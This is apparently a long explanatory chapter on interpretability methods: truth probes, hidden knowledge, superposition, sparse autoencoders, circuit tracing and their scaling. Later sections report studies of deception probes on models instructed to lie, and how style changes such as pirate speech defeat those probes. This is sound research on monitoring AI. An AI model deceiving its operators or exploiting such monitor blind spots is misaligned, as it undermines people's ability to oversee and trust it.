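Uneven training data matters because the failures people most want to catch are rare. Canavan and colleagues collected sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that trained on them reached an AUC above 0.75.

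A probe trained only on comparisons of numbers did better. In the larger model, it ranked safe command sequences above malicious ones with an AUC of 0.87, which is some evidence that models represent something like truth across subjects. However, a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so the probe may have been partly detecting which model wrote the commands rather than whether they were malicious.

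CCS did at least as well with a training set of entirely wrong maths solutions as with a balanced one, but much worse with a set of entirely correct solutions. The first result is unexpected. If every solution is wrong, then every version ending in "true" is a false claim and every version ending in "false" is a true one, so subtracting the average of each group, as CCS does, should remove the difference that the probe needs.

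For questions without a definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths solutions with political opinions, such as views on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and opinions something in between. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½V(maths) / [½V(maths) + ½V(opinions) + ¼(difference between the averages)²]

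where V is the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread. If the maths scores have a variance of 9, the opinions have a variance of 1 and the averages are equal, the result is 4.5 / 5, or 90%. If both sets of scores have the same average and spread, it is 50%. Every method scored below 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well. A user who saw only the scores could not have told a solved problem from a matter of opinion.

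Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining methods would help. They trained some probes on both the CCS loss and easy labelled examples, so that the labels might exclude irrelevant properties. They also combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in case one of them tracked truth when the most prominent one did not. Some combinations gave each new probe a positive weight if it agreed with the rest on more than half the examples and a negative weight otherwise. Others gave the most weight to the probes that did best on the easy examples.

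The combinations sometimes did better. On the political statements, only combinations of probes built from the main directions of variation in the activations gave results that matched the instruction to judge factual correctness. But no combination worked reliably across the datasets. A normalising method designed to reduce distractions also made little difference on the professor's opinions.

Some of these tests are still unrealistic, especially the mixture of maths and politics, and Canavan and colleagues did not try methods that retrain the whole model. But their main worry seems right. If people have no correct answers to check a probe against, they could not tell that it had learned the wrong property.

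### A model that always answered YES

Even a probe that finds the right property may detect something that the model's output already reveals. In September 2026, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli investigated this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, using Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They gave it premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others each differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not".

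The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its activations distinguished the valid conclusions from the flawed ones with an AUC of 0.96. The problems came from 30 logical structures, and every test used a structure absent from the probe's training data.

This apparently hidden knowledge also seems to be present in the scores the model uses to pick its answer. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the score for NO from the score for YES. Without any training, this difference, the logit margin, was enough on its own to rank valid conclusions above flawed ones with an AUC of 0.89.

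The model's answer was YES whenever the margin was above zero, which was always the case. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.1, and two flawed ones have margins of 2.7 and 2.2. Both valid conclusions rank above both flawed ones, but all four answers are YES. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2.9 makes all four answers correct. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold of about 2.9 on 29 of the logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

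They got the same result without individual labels by setting the threshold at the median margin. They could do this because they knew that half the conclusions were valid. The SmartVault's owner would not know what share of plans end in theft, so the shortcut would be less useful to them. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, the ranking changed much less, and accuracy rose to 82%.

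The constant YES may not come from training that rewards models for being agreeable, because Villuri and colleagues found a similar bias in the model before that training.

The AUC of 0.96 also overstates how much logical reasoning the model did. A probe given the conclusions without the premises still had an AUC of 0.82, presumably because many of the altered sentences sounded less plausible. Better evidence comes from flawed conclusions that kept the same words but swapped their roles. On these, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and only 0.59 without them, so the model must have compared the conclusion with the premises to some extent.

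### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the logit margin together to work out why a model's answers carry no information.

| Case | Logit margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Reading the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that a linear probe can offer |

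The result on the logic problems was mostly due to miscalibration. The probe had a real but small advantage over the margin, 0.076, which shrank to 0.008 in a model with 8 billion parameters.

The researchers wrote a maze task to check that the comparison would not indicate hidden knowledge in every case. In this task, no conclusion could sound more plausible than another. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to say whether a stated final position is correct. Every wrong position was the right answer to a different problem, so the model could not tell from the position alone whether it was correct. The model again answered YES every time.

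| Task for Qwen3-0.6B | AUC of the conclusion alone | AUC of the logit margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Maze, 2–3 moves | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Maze, 4–6 moves | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

With four to six moves, there was almost nothing for a threshold or linear probe to recover, probably because the model could not work out the ant's position. With two or three moves, the probe beat the margin by 0.118. This gap is larger than the one on the logic problems, so moving the threshold would not always recover most of what a model has computed.

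The researchers found a different failure when they replaced YES and NO with the arbitrary labels A and B. In one arrangement, the margin of a model with 4 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that it ranked nearly every flawed conclusion above every valid one, as if the model had swapped the two labels. Reversing the answers would have fixed this, but moving the threshold could not.

Villuri and colleagues also show how easily researchers can mistake information visible in a model's output for hidden knowledge. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted whether a conclusion was correct. For one model, these features had an AUC of 0.95 under a strict standard of correctness, compared with 0.82 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could see in the text. The activations may still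 have held more information, but a probe has to beat such simple comparisons before its success is evidence of hidden knowledge.

The study tested only artificial problems and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not alter activations to see whether a model used what the probe found.

### How a 40% gap can remain

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what people call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. But Gekhman and colleagues found that probes outperformed the best output-based score by a relative 40% on average. The models in the two studies overlap in size, so size alone does not explain the difference.

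A misplaced threshold cannot explain the 40% either. Gekhman and colleagues counted how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. Their question about the maker of the Volvo B58 bus shows how this works. When they asked the model whether each candidate answer was right, it gave "True" these probabilities:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of "True" |
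|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | 0.980 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.980 |
| BMW | No | 0.941 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.926 |
| BMW engines | No | 0.245 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 |

"Volvo Buses" scores higher than three of the four wrong answers and ties with the fourth. "Volvo" scores higher than two. Five of the eight pairs of correct and wrong answers are therefore ordered correctly, or 0.625. No threshold would accept both correct answers and reject all the wrong ones, because two wrong answers score at least as high as "Volvo". The probe ordered all eight pairs correctly, a relative gain of 60% on this question.

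The 40% is therefore best compared with the ranking result from Villuri and colleagues, whose probe had an AUC about 9% higher than the margin's on the logic problems. The rise in accuracy from 50% to 81% measures the effect of the threshold, which Gekhman and colleagues had excluded from the start.

The tasks probably account for much of the remaining difference. Villuri and colleagues put everything the model needed into the prompt, whereas Gekhman and colleagues asked for obscure facts about spouses and record labels, which the model had to recall from its weights. Gekhman and colleagues also took most of the wrong answers from the model's own attempts. The model assigns these mistakes the highest probability, so its output scores are especially unlikely to rank them below the correct answer.

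The two studies agree that some of the knowledge that looks hidden when a model writes an answer becomes visible when someone asks it to check one. In all 12 combinations of model and subject that Gekhman and colleagues tested, asking the model to judge an answer revealed more knowledge than measuring the probability that it would write that answer. The judgements were especially good for Llama, which is why its gap was the smallest.

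The 40% should also be treated with some caution because the probe was trained on labelled answers to a separate set of questions, while the output scores had no such training. The probe may have learned how correct answers tend to be worded, for instance that a company's full name is more often right than a short one. Comparing answers to the same question prevents the probe from relying on the question's difficulty, but not on the answer's wording. A baseline given only the text of each answer, like the one Villuri and colleagues used, would show how much the wording matters.

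The practical gain was small. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues then drew 1,000 answers to each question and let the probe choose among them, which raised accuracy to 23.7%. Choosing the answer the model was most likely to write gave 22.3%. The probe's choices would have been right 32.0% of the time if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

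## Why networks that store more concepts are harder to read

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AIs' thoughts will become harder to read, but they say little about which part of the reading will fail. One possible cause is that networks seem to pack many concepts into a limited number of activations. This makes networks hard to read, though it affects some kinds of reading much more than others.

### Neurons that respond to several things

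A neuron is the unit that computes one activation in a layer. Reading a network would be easy if each neuron stood for one concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons in image classifiers, such as those that detect curves, come close to this. Single-concept neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

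Even a neuron with a clear meaning may have little effect on a model's performance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers found neurons that detect French text and switched one off. Loss rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

### Storing more features than dimensions

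The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. If a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations, features at right angles do not interfere. A layer with d activations has room for only d such directions, but far more if the angles only need to be close to right angles.

The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 if the directions are the same. A standard estimate guarantees room for at least

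N = e^(dε²/4)

directions whose overlaps are all smaller than ε. Take ε = 0.1, which keeps every angle within six degrees of a right angle. A layer with 4,096 activations then has room for at least 28,000 directions, and one with 8,192 for more than 780 million.

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to see whether they would use this extra room. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five:

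h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the five features, W holds a direction for each one, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The training loss gave more weight to errors on some features than on others. When every feature was active all the time, the network stored the two features with the most weight at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

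An opposite pair stores two features, A and B, in the single number h = A − B. The network recovers A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h). If A is 1 and B is 0, h is 1 and both recovered values are correct. If both are 1, h is 0 and both are wrongly recovered as 0. But if each feature is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 1% of inputs.

Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear readout of h can account for only half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout accounts for 89% in this example and more if the features are rarer. A linear probe could therefore do poorly even though the network has stored the information and can recover it.

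*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. But training favours features that reduce the loss, whether or not they matter for safety, so a feature that is rarely needed but very important when it is might still share its space with many others.

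It is less certain how much of the mixing of features in real networks comes from superposition, and Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured this in a trained model. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because a network could store two features in two neurons along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the directions are at right angles. The best argument for superposition may be that language models know about far more people, places and subjects than a layer has activations.

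### How much overlap blurs a reading

Suppose that a layer's features have random directions of length 1, and that you read one feature by measuring the activations along its direction. The reading is the feature's own value plus some noise from every other active feature:

reading = own value + Σ (other feature's value × its overlap with the chosen feature)

We can find the typical overlap by rotating the axes so that the chosen feature points along the first one. Another feature's overlap with it is then that other feature's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and for a random direction each square has the same average, so the first square averages 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d, or 0.016 when d is 4,096.

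If k other features are active, each with a value of 1, some add to the reading and others subtract from it. The square of their combined effect averages k/d, so the typical noise is √(k/d). The table also shows how often the noise alone would push the reading for an absent feature above a cut-off of 0.5, assuming the noise is normally distributed.

| Activations in the layer (d) | Other active features (k) | Typical noise | False alarms |
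|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 4,096 | 1,600 | 0.63 | 21% |
| 16,384 | 100 | 0.08 | almost none |
| 16,384 | 1,600 | 0.31 | 5% |

The formula depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the network stores. A layer could store a million features or a billion, and a reading would be equally clear if only 100 of them were active. Making the layer wider reduces the noise. A larger network would therefore make a direction that researchers already know harder to read only if the number of active features grew faster than the width.

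This is an average, and the result could be much worse for some inputs, whether by chance or by design. If 100 features with overlaps of 0.016 all pushed the reading the same way, they would add 1.6, more than the chosen feature itself. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that linear readings can guard against every such combination only if the width grows nearly with the square of k. Non-linear methods can do so with a width roughly proportional to k.

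On the other hand, real networks may have less interference than random directions would produce. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks often placed features that occur together at right angles to each other. As with truth and fame, a probe can also cancel interference by using a different direction from that of the feature it reads. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), an overlap of 0.6. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" without interference from "happy". When there are more features than dimensions, a probe can't cancel every other feature this way, but it can cancel the ones that interfere most.

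Rare features are hard to detect reliably even when their direction is known. With a false-alarm rate of 0.07%, a feature present in one input out of 10,000 would produce about seven false alarms for every real case. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 would remove nearly all the false alarms but miss about a tenth of the real cases.

### What gets harder as networks grow

A larger network probably has more features to find, though nobody knows how many more. In the toy networks, doubling the width doubled the number of features learned. In theory, the number could grow much faster, since doubling the width can square the number of directions that fit.

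A network also has to compute its features, which takes more neurons than storing them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of tasks, networks need at least about √(m log m) neurons to compute m outputs in superposition. Under this bound, doubling the number of neurons could at most roughly quadruple the number of outputs. The proof concerns networks that can be set up to do any task in a large family, so a network trained for one task could need fewer neurons.

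Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear in a large enough network. It might if the world contained a fixed number of useful features. But they note that language models store information about people with modest public presences, including some of the researchers themselves, who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. A larger model can always store information about someone more obscure.

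Some features also don't fit along a single direction. Shi and colleagues describe language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, Tuesday and Sunday give the same reading along the direction of Monday because they are equally far from it on either side. You need a second direction to tell them apart. Other quantities follow curves that are harder to describe, and a probe that measures along one straight line could recover only part of them.

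Following a calculation through a network is harder still. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the network handled more than 40 features. In a similar network, one neuron served two features and interfered with one of them, while another neuron suppressed the error. Someone who studied either neuron alone would misunderstand what it did. In a large model, a reader would have to separate useful steps from such corrections across dozens of layers.

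### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition hides features by making them overlap, researchers can try to separate them again. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained for this purpose. Its encoder turns a layer's activations, h, into a much longer list of numbers, z, most of which should be 0. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

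U and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of D is a direction that might correspond to one of the network's features, and each number in z gives the strength of one direction. Together, the directions form a dictionary. In the simplest version, training tries to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … )

The first part measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the activations. The second part, the sparsity penalty, discourages long explanations, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

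For example, a dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations might be (1.2, 1.6). The decoder could rebuild them exactly as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the two-feature explanation and 0.20 for the one-feature explanation, so training pushes toward the one-feature explanation. People or another AI system interpret that feature only after training, by looking for a pattern in the inputs that activate it.

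The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate features. Using 1.95 times the third direction instead of 2 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, which lowers their total. Some newer versions avoid this by fixing how many features can be active instead of penalising their size.

### How a dictionary can split, merge or miss features

A sparse autoencoder finds a concise description of a network's activations, which may not match how the network organises information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for cats that splits into features for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats in a larger dictionary. Each description is accurate, but someone looking for "cat" in the larger dictionary would no longer find it in a single feature.

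A related failure, called absorption, is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words beginning with "e" and another for the word "elephant". Instead of activating both for "elephant", the autoencoder can include "begins with e" in the direction for "elephant" and leave the general feature inactive. The general feature still seems to mean "begins with e", because it activates on nearly every other word that begins with "e". If a feature for deception had a similar gap, an alarm based on it could miss one type of deception completely.

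Dictionaries can also merge things that usually occur together. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents a single word for both. The word saves effort until the person needs to describe a tree with no pavement beside it.

Other concepts are missing from the dictionary because they rarely come up in its training data. According to Sharkey and colleagues, dictionaries trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats have one. A dictionary may also split a curved feature into many entries, each covering a small piece of the curve.

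Peng and colleagues argue that splitting may be less of a problem than it seems. They assume that a network has a fixed set of basic features and show mathematically that larger dictionaries should recover more of them, starting with the most common. To test this, they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in all five larger sizes. Some general features disappeared as dictionaries grew, then returned in the largest ones alongside their more specific versions.

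This is encouraging evidence that dictionaries find something stable. But the theory also implies that the rarest features appear last, and Peng and colleagues say the true number of features is unknown and probably very large. Their results depend on allowing a suitable number of features to be active at once. Stability also doesn't show that a network uses the features.

### Checking one fact or listing them all

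Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways of studying a network. Researchers can choose a concept and look for the part of the network that represents it, as they do with truth probes. They can also divide the network into parts and try to work out what each one does, as they do with sparse autoencoders.

Checking for one fact remains practical as networks grow. A linear probe for a layer with 4,096 activations has 4,097 parameters, and doubling the layer's width only roughly doubles that. Training a probe for a rare fact is also less of a problem, because researchers can write their own examples of it. They can ignore most of the other features, as long as those features don't interfere too much.

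Listing every concept takes far more weights. A dictionary of a million features for the same layer needs about 8 billion in its encoder and decoder. If doubling the layer's width also doubles the number of features, as it did in the toy networks, the dictionary needs four times as many weights. A larger network usually has more layers too, and each may need its own dictionary.

Researchers can't write examples of a feature they haven't thought of, so they have to wait for it to appear in the data. If it appears once in a million tokens, they need about a billion tokens to see it a thousand times. Naming a million features at one minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work. AI systems can suggest names faster, but someone has to check them.

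The number of possible connections between features grows even faster. A thousand features form about 500,000 pairs, and ten thousand form about 50 million. The features in most pairs are probably unrelated, but researchers don't know in advance which pairs are the exceptions.

Researchers also have no obvious point at which to stop enlarging a dictionary. They choose its size, so finding 30 million entries does not show that the network has 30 million features. Some entries may be duplicates, and some features may be missing from the dictionary.

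Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list because, unlike a probe for one chosen fact, it could help show that a model will never deliberately deceive people and could reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for.

The SmartVault's owner needs only one fact from the network, and a wider network could give a clearer reading of it. But to rule out a probe that tracks what a human observer believes, the owner has to find at least the features that could be mistaken for the right one, even if most of the network remains unexplained.

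## What happened to reading methods as networks grew

The arithmetic of superposition suggests that listing everything a network represents should take far more work as the network grows, but that reading a single known fact does not necessarily get harder. Researchers have measured the difficulty of both tasks in models of different sizes. They have also tried to trace circuits, the chains of computation that lead from a prompt to a particular answer.

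### Feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2023, Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find readable features in a one-layer language model. A major worry was that the method would not work on the much larger models people used. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models at the time, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the model's middle layer.

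| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

A dead feature is one that never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many entries as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that became active in the sample. Some of the "dead" features may have been rare, since a feature for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens would usually be inactive throughout such a sample.

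The method worked on the larger model. Templeton and colleagues found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm, errors in code and deception. Many responded to the same idea in several languages, and even in images, although the researchers had trained the dictionaries only on text. Strengthening or weakening a feature often changed the model's output in the way the feature's label suggested. The researchers warned against reading too much into the deception feature, because a model can represent the idea of lying without lying itself.

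The dictionaries were also incomplete. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and they left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. The rarer a concept was, the larger a dictionary had to be to include a feature for it. This is a problem for safety, because a plan to deceive a model's operators might be among the rarest things the model represents.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues measured how much such gaps worsen a model's predictions. They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Their improved training method left only 7% of the features dead. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's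 computing power.

A more common measure makes the same dictionary look nearly perfect, with 98.2% of GPT-4's performance preserved. It compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Setting them to zero ruins a model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If a model's loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 when the activations are zero, a score of 98.2% means a loss of 2.18. The extra 0.18 matters because developers may need many times more computing power to reduce a large model's loss by that much.

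Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design. With the number of active features fixed, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This is the most direct evidence that larger networks are harder to describe in full.

The cost of training rises faster than the size of the dictionary. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as

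tokens ∝ (number of features)^0.65

The compute needed to train a dictionary is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of tokens. A dictionary with ten times as many features needs about 4.5 times as many tokens, and so about 45 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues expect the requirement to grow even faster eventually, because each feature would otherwise have too few examples to learn from.

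Larger dictionaries generally did better on the team's other tests, such as one that checked whether any single feature matched a known concept like the language of a text. But many features still responded to unrelated things, especially in GPT-4. The researchers thought better methods and larger dictionaries might fix this.

Both studies are now more than two years old, and later work has only partly revised their conclusions. Peng and colleagues found that many features stay stable as dictionaries grow, but Google DeepMind's probes built from such features performed disappointingly. As networks have grown, this method has suffered mainly because a complete dictionary takes more compute to build and is harder to recognise as complete.

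### Tracing a circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

A circuit shows how a network gets from the representations a dictionary describes at one point to those at the next. Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried all three on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. Earlier circuit studies had mostly used far smaller models.

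Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, a skill that only the largest version of the model had. The largest version chose the correct letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version chose it 26% of the time, about as often as guessing. The smaller version did slightly better, at 32%, when the researchers scored the text of each answer instead of its letter. It seems to have known some of the answers without being able to connect them to the letters A, B, C and D. The researchers wanted to know how the largest version made that connection.

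Each of Chinchilla's 80 layers has 64 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one block of neurons. That makes 5,200 components in total. Apart from a scaling factor, the model's score for each letter is the sum of these components' contributions, so the researchers could calculate from a single run how much each one raised the score of the correct letter.

45 components, less than 1% of the total, supplied 80% of the positive contributions. To check that these components mattered, the researchers copied the components' activations from one question into a run on another. Chinchilla then usually gave the first question's correct letter. The methods for finding the important components worked about as well as they did on small models.

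Understanding those parts was harder. The most interesting heads copied the label of the correct answer to the end of the prompt. Such a head finds the label by comparing a list of numbers at the end of the prompt, called a query, with another list at each label, called a key. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could reduce what distinguished these lists to three numbers without worsening the heads' performance. In one head, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron.

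The researchers guessed that the three numbers represented an answer's place in the list, such as "second item", in which case the labels shouldn't matter. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. When they used the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly and the simplified heads did not seem to help at all. The heads apparently tracked partly the position and partly the familiar letters.

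That failure is modest in research on exam questions but would matter more in a safety check, because an account that holds for the usual inputs and breaks down for slightly different ones could miss the cases that most need checking. Lieberum and colleagues also explained only the last stage of the calculation, so it remained unknown how Chinchilla determined which answer was right.

The two components with the largest direct contributions had much less effect when the researchers changed them and let the rest of the network respond. Later components may have compensated for the change, but the researchers had no satisfying explanation. They called their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory" and the work very labour-intensive.

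In this case, size made no clear difference to finding the circuit's components. It is harder to say whether size made them more difficult to understand, because the smaller versions of Chinchilla lacked the skill and so could not be used for comparison.

### Probes in small and large models

Several studies have found that probes work better on larger models. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) searched Pythia, a set of language models trained at different sizes for research, for directions related to whether a model knows a fact. Probe accuracy relative to a random baseline rose steadily with model size. The gains were greater on new examples than on the training examples, so they didn't come just from the probes having more numbers with which to memorise the answers.

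*From Directions to Cones* (2025) studied Gemma and Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that the smaller ones separated true and false statements less clearly. On the logic problems Villuri and colleagues gave to Qwen3 models, the probe's AUC rose from 0.964 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.989 at 8 billion. The logit margin, which needs no access to the activations, improved much more, from 0.887 to 0.980. By 4 billion parameters, the direction the model used to choose its answer separated valid from flawed conclusions as well as the best probe did.

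But when Villuri and colleagues let the models reply freely, accuracy fell from 93.2% at 4 billion parameters to 84.8% at 8 billion, because 113 of the larger model's 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. When the researchers allowed only those two answers, the larger model did slightly better than the smaller one. Someone who saw only the free replies could have concluded that the larger model reasoned worse.

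Part of the improvement in probes may come from what larger models know rather than from how they represent it. Suppose a model knows a share q of the facts in a test and its probe gives high scores to the true statements it recognises, low scores to the false ones, and middling scores to the rest. The probe then has to guess only when it compares a true statement and a false one that the model doesn't recognise. Its AUC is

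AUC = 1 − ½(1 − q)²

The AUC is 0.92 if the model has learned 60% of the facts and 0.995 if it has learned 90%, even though the probe works the same way in both cases.

Some evidence supports this explanation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a full linear probe with a reading along a single truth axis in fourteen small models from six families. The single axis missed more in models that could produce fewer of the facts. The study also shows how easily a small sample can suggest a trend with model size. After the layer where the truth signal was strongest, attention heads and blocks of neurons pushed that signal in opposite directions. Measurements on four models had linked this pattern to scale, but across ten models it did not follow parameter count.

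Truth directions may also have a limit that growth alone doesn't remove. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that they are reliable mainly when a model has to recall a fact, and that they fail when it has to calculate and store intermediate results to judge a statement. A probe that works well on "Paris is the capital of France" may therefore be unreliable for checking whether a long calculation is correct.

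If different models represent truth in similar ways, researchers might not have to train new probes for each model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) converted probes for truthfulness and sentiment from one model for use in another. They used a linear map between the two models' activations, fitted on unlabeled, neutral text. The converted probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. If the second model's own probe had an AUC of 0.80, the converted one would score between about 0.74 and 0.77. But the three models tested had 8, 9 and 12 billion parameters, so this doesn't show that a probe from a small model would work on one a hundred times larger.

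### A deception probe that seemed to fail at larger sizes

The most detailed recent comparison, Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), first seemed to show that increasing model size made probes less reliable. Kumar asked each of four versions of Google's Gemma 3 to answer 1,000 factual questions twice, once honestly and once falsely. Kumar then trained linear probes to distinguish the two conditions from the activations at the end of each reply.

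He then tested the same probes on replies in eight unusual styles, such as the speech of a pirate, a child or a robot. The table gives the probes' AUC.

| Parameters | Ordinary replies | Average over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.65 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.76 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.61 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.49 |

In the largest model, an instruction to talk like a pirate reduced a probe's accuracy from nearly perfect to chance. Kumar suggests that the probes had learned superficial differences between honest and dishonest replies. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which would remove those differences.

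To test whether better training would help, Kumar added replies in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The new probes scored 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. He concludes that the apparent effect of size came entirely from the narrow training data.

His own figures suggest that most of the improvement came from reading the largest model at a different layer. In the second experiment, he read it at layer 34 instead of layer 27, and a probe trained only on ordinary replies scored 0.92 on the four test styles, compared with an average of 0.49 for the same styles in the first experiment. Training on more styles added only about 0.06. The same kind of probe also scored 0.92 on the 4-billion-parameter model in the second experiment, so the two sizes already matched before the extra training.

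Choosing which layer to read therefore becomes a practical problem as models grow. The smallest Gemma model has 26 layers and the largest has 62. The largest model's middle layers may all look equally good on ordinary data, but one may still work when the style changes while another fails. Kumar's estimates of the best layer were also very uncertain, with ranges that covered most of the network, and showed no consistent pattern across model sizes.

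The nearly perfect scores are weak evidence that the probe detected deception itself. In 29–41% of the cases that Kumar labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. For the two sizes he checked, the probe detected these cases just as well, so it was probably detecting the instruction rather than a false reply. Because the probe scored at least 0.998 at every model size, the test was too easy to show whether probing works better on larger models.

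Kumar also used probes trained on one kind of deception, such as role-play, to detect another. He argues that the kinds become more distinct as models grow. His six combinations average 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42, from the smallest model to the largest. The average fell only for the largest model, and none was much better than guessing. This failure to detect other kinds of deception is a serious weakness of the probes, but there is little sign that model size caused it.

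Kumar cites a 2025 study by Boxo and colleagues that found a clearer benefit from size. Their deception probes performed close to chance on Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached an accuracy of 0.8 to 0.9 on models with 7 to 14 billion. Together, the results suggest that simple facts are easier to read in larger models, but that size makes no consistent difference to detecting deception. Most of these results come from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the most capable systems now in use.

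### Complexity that a parameter count misses

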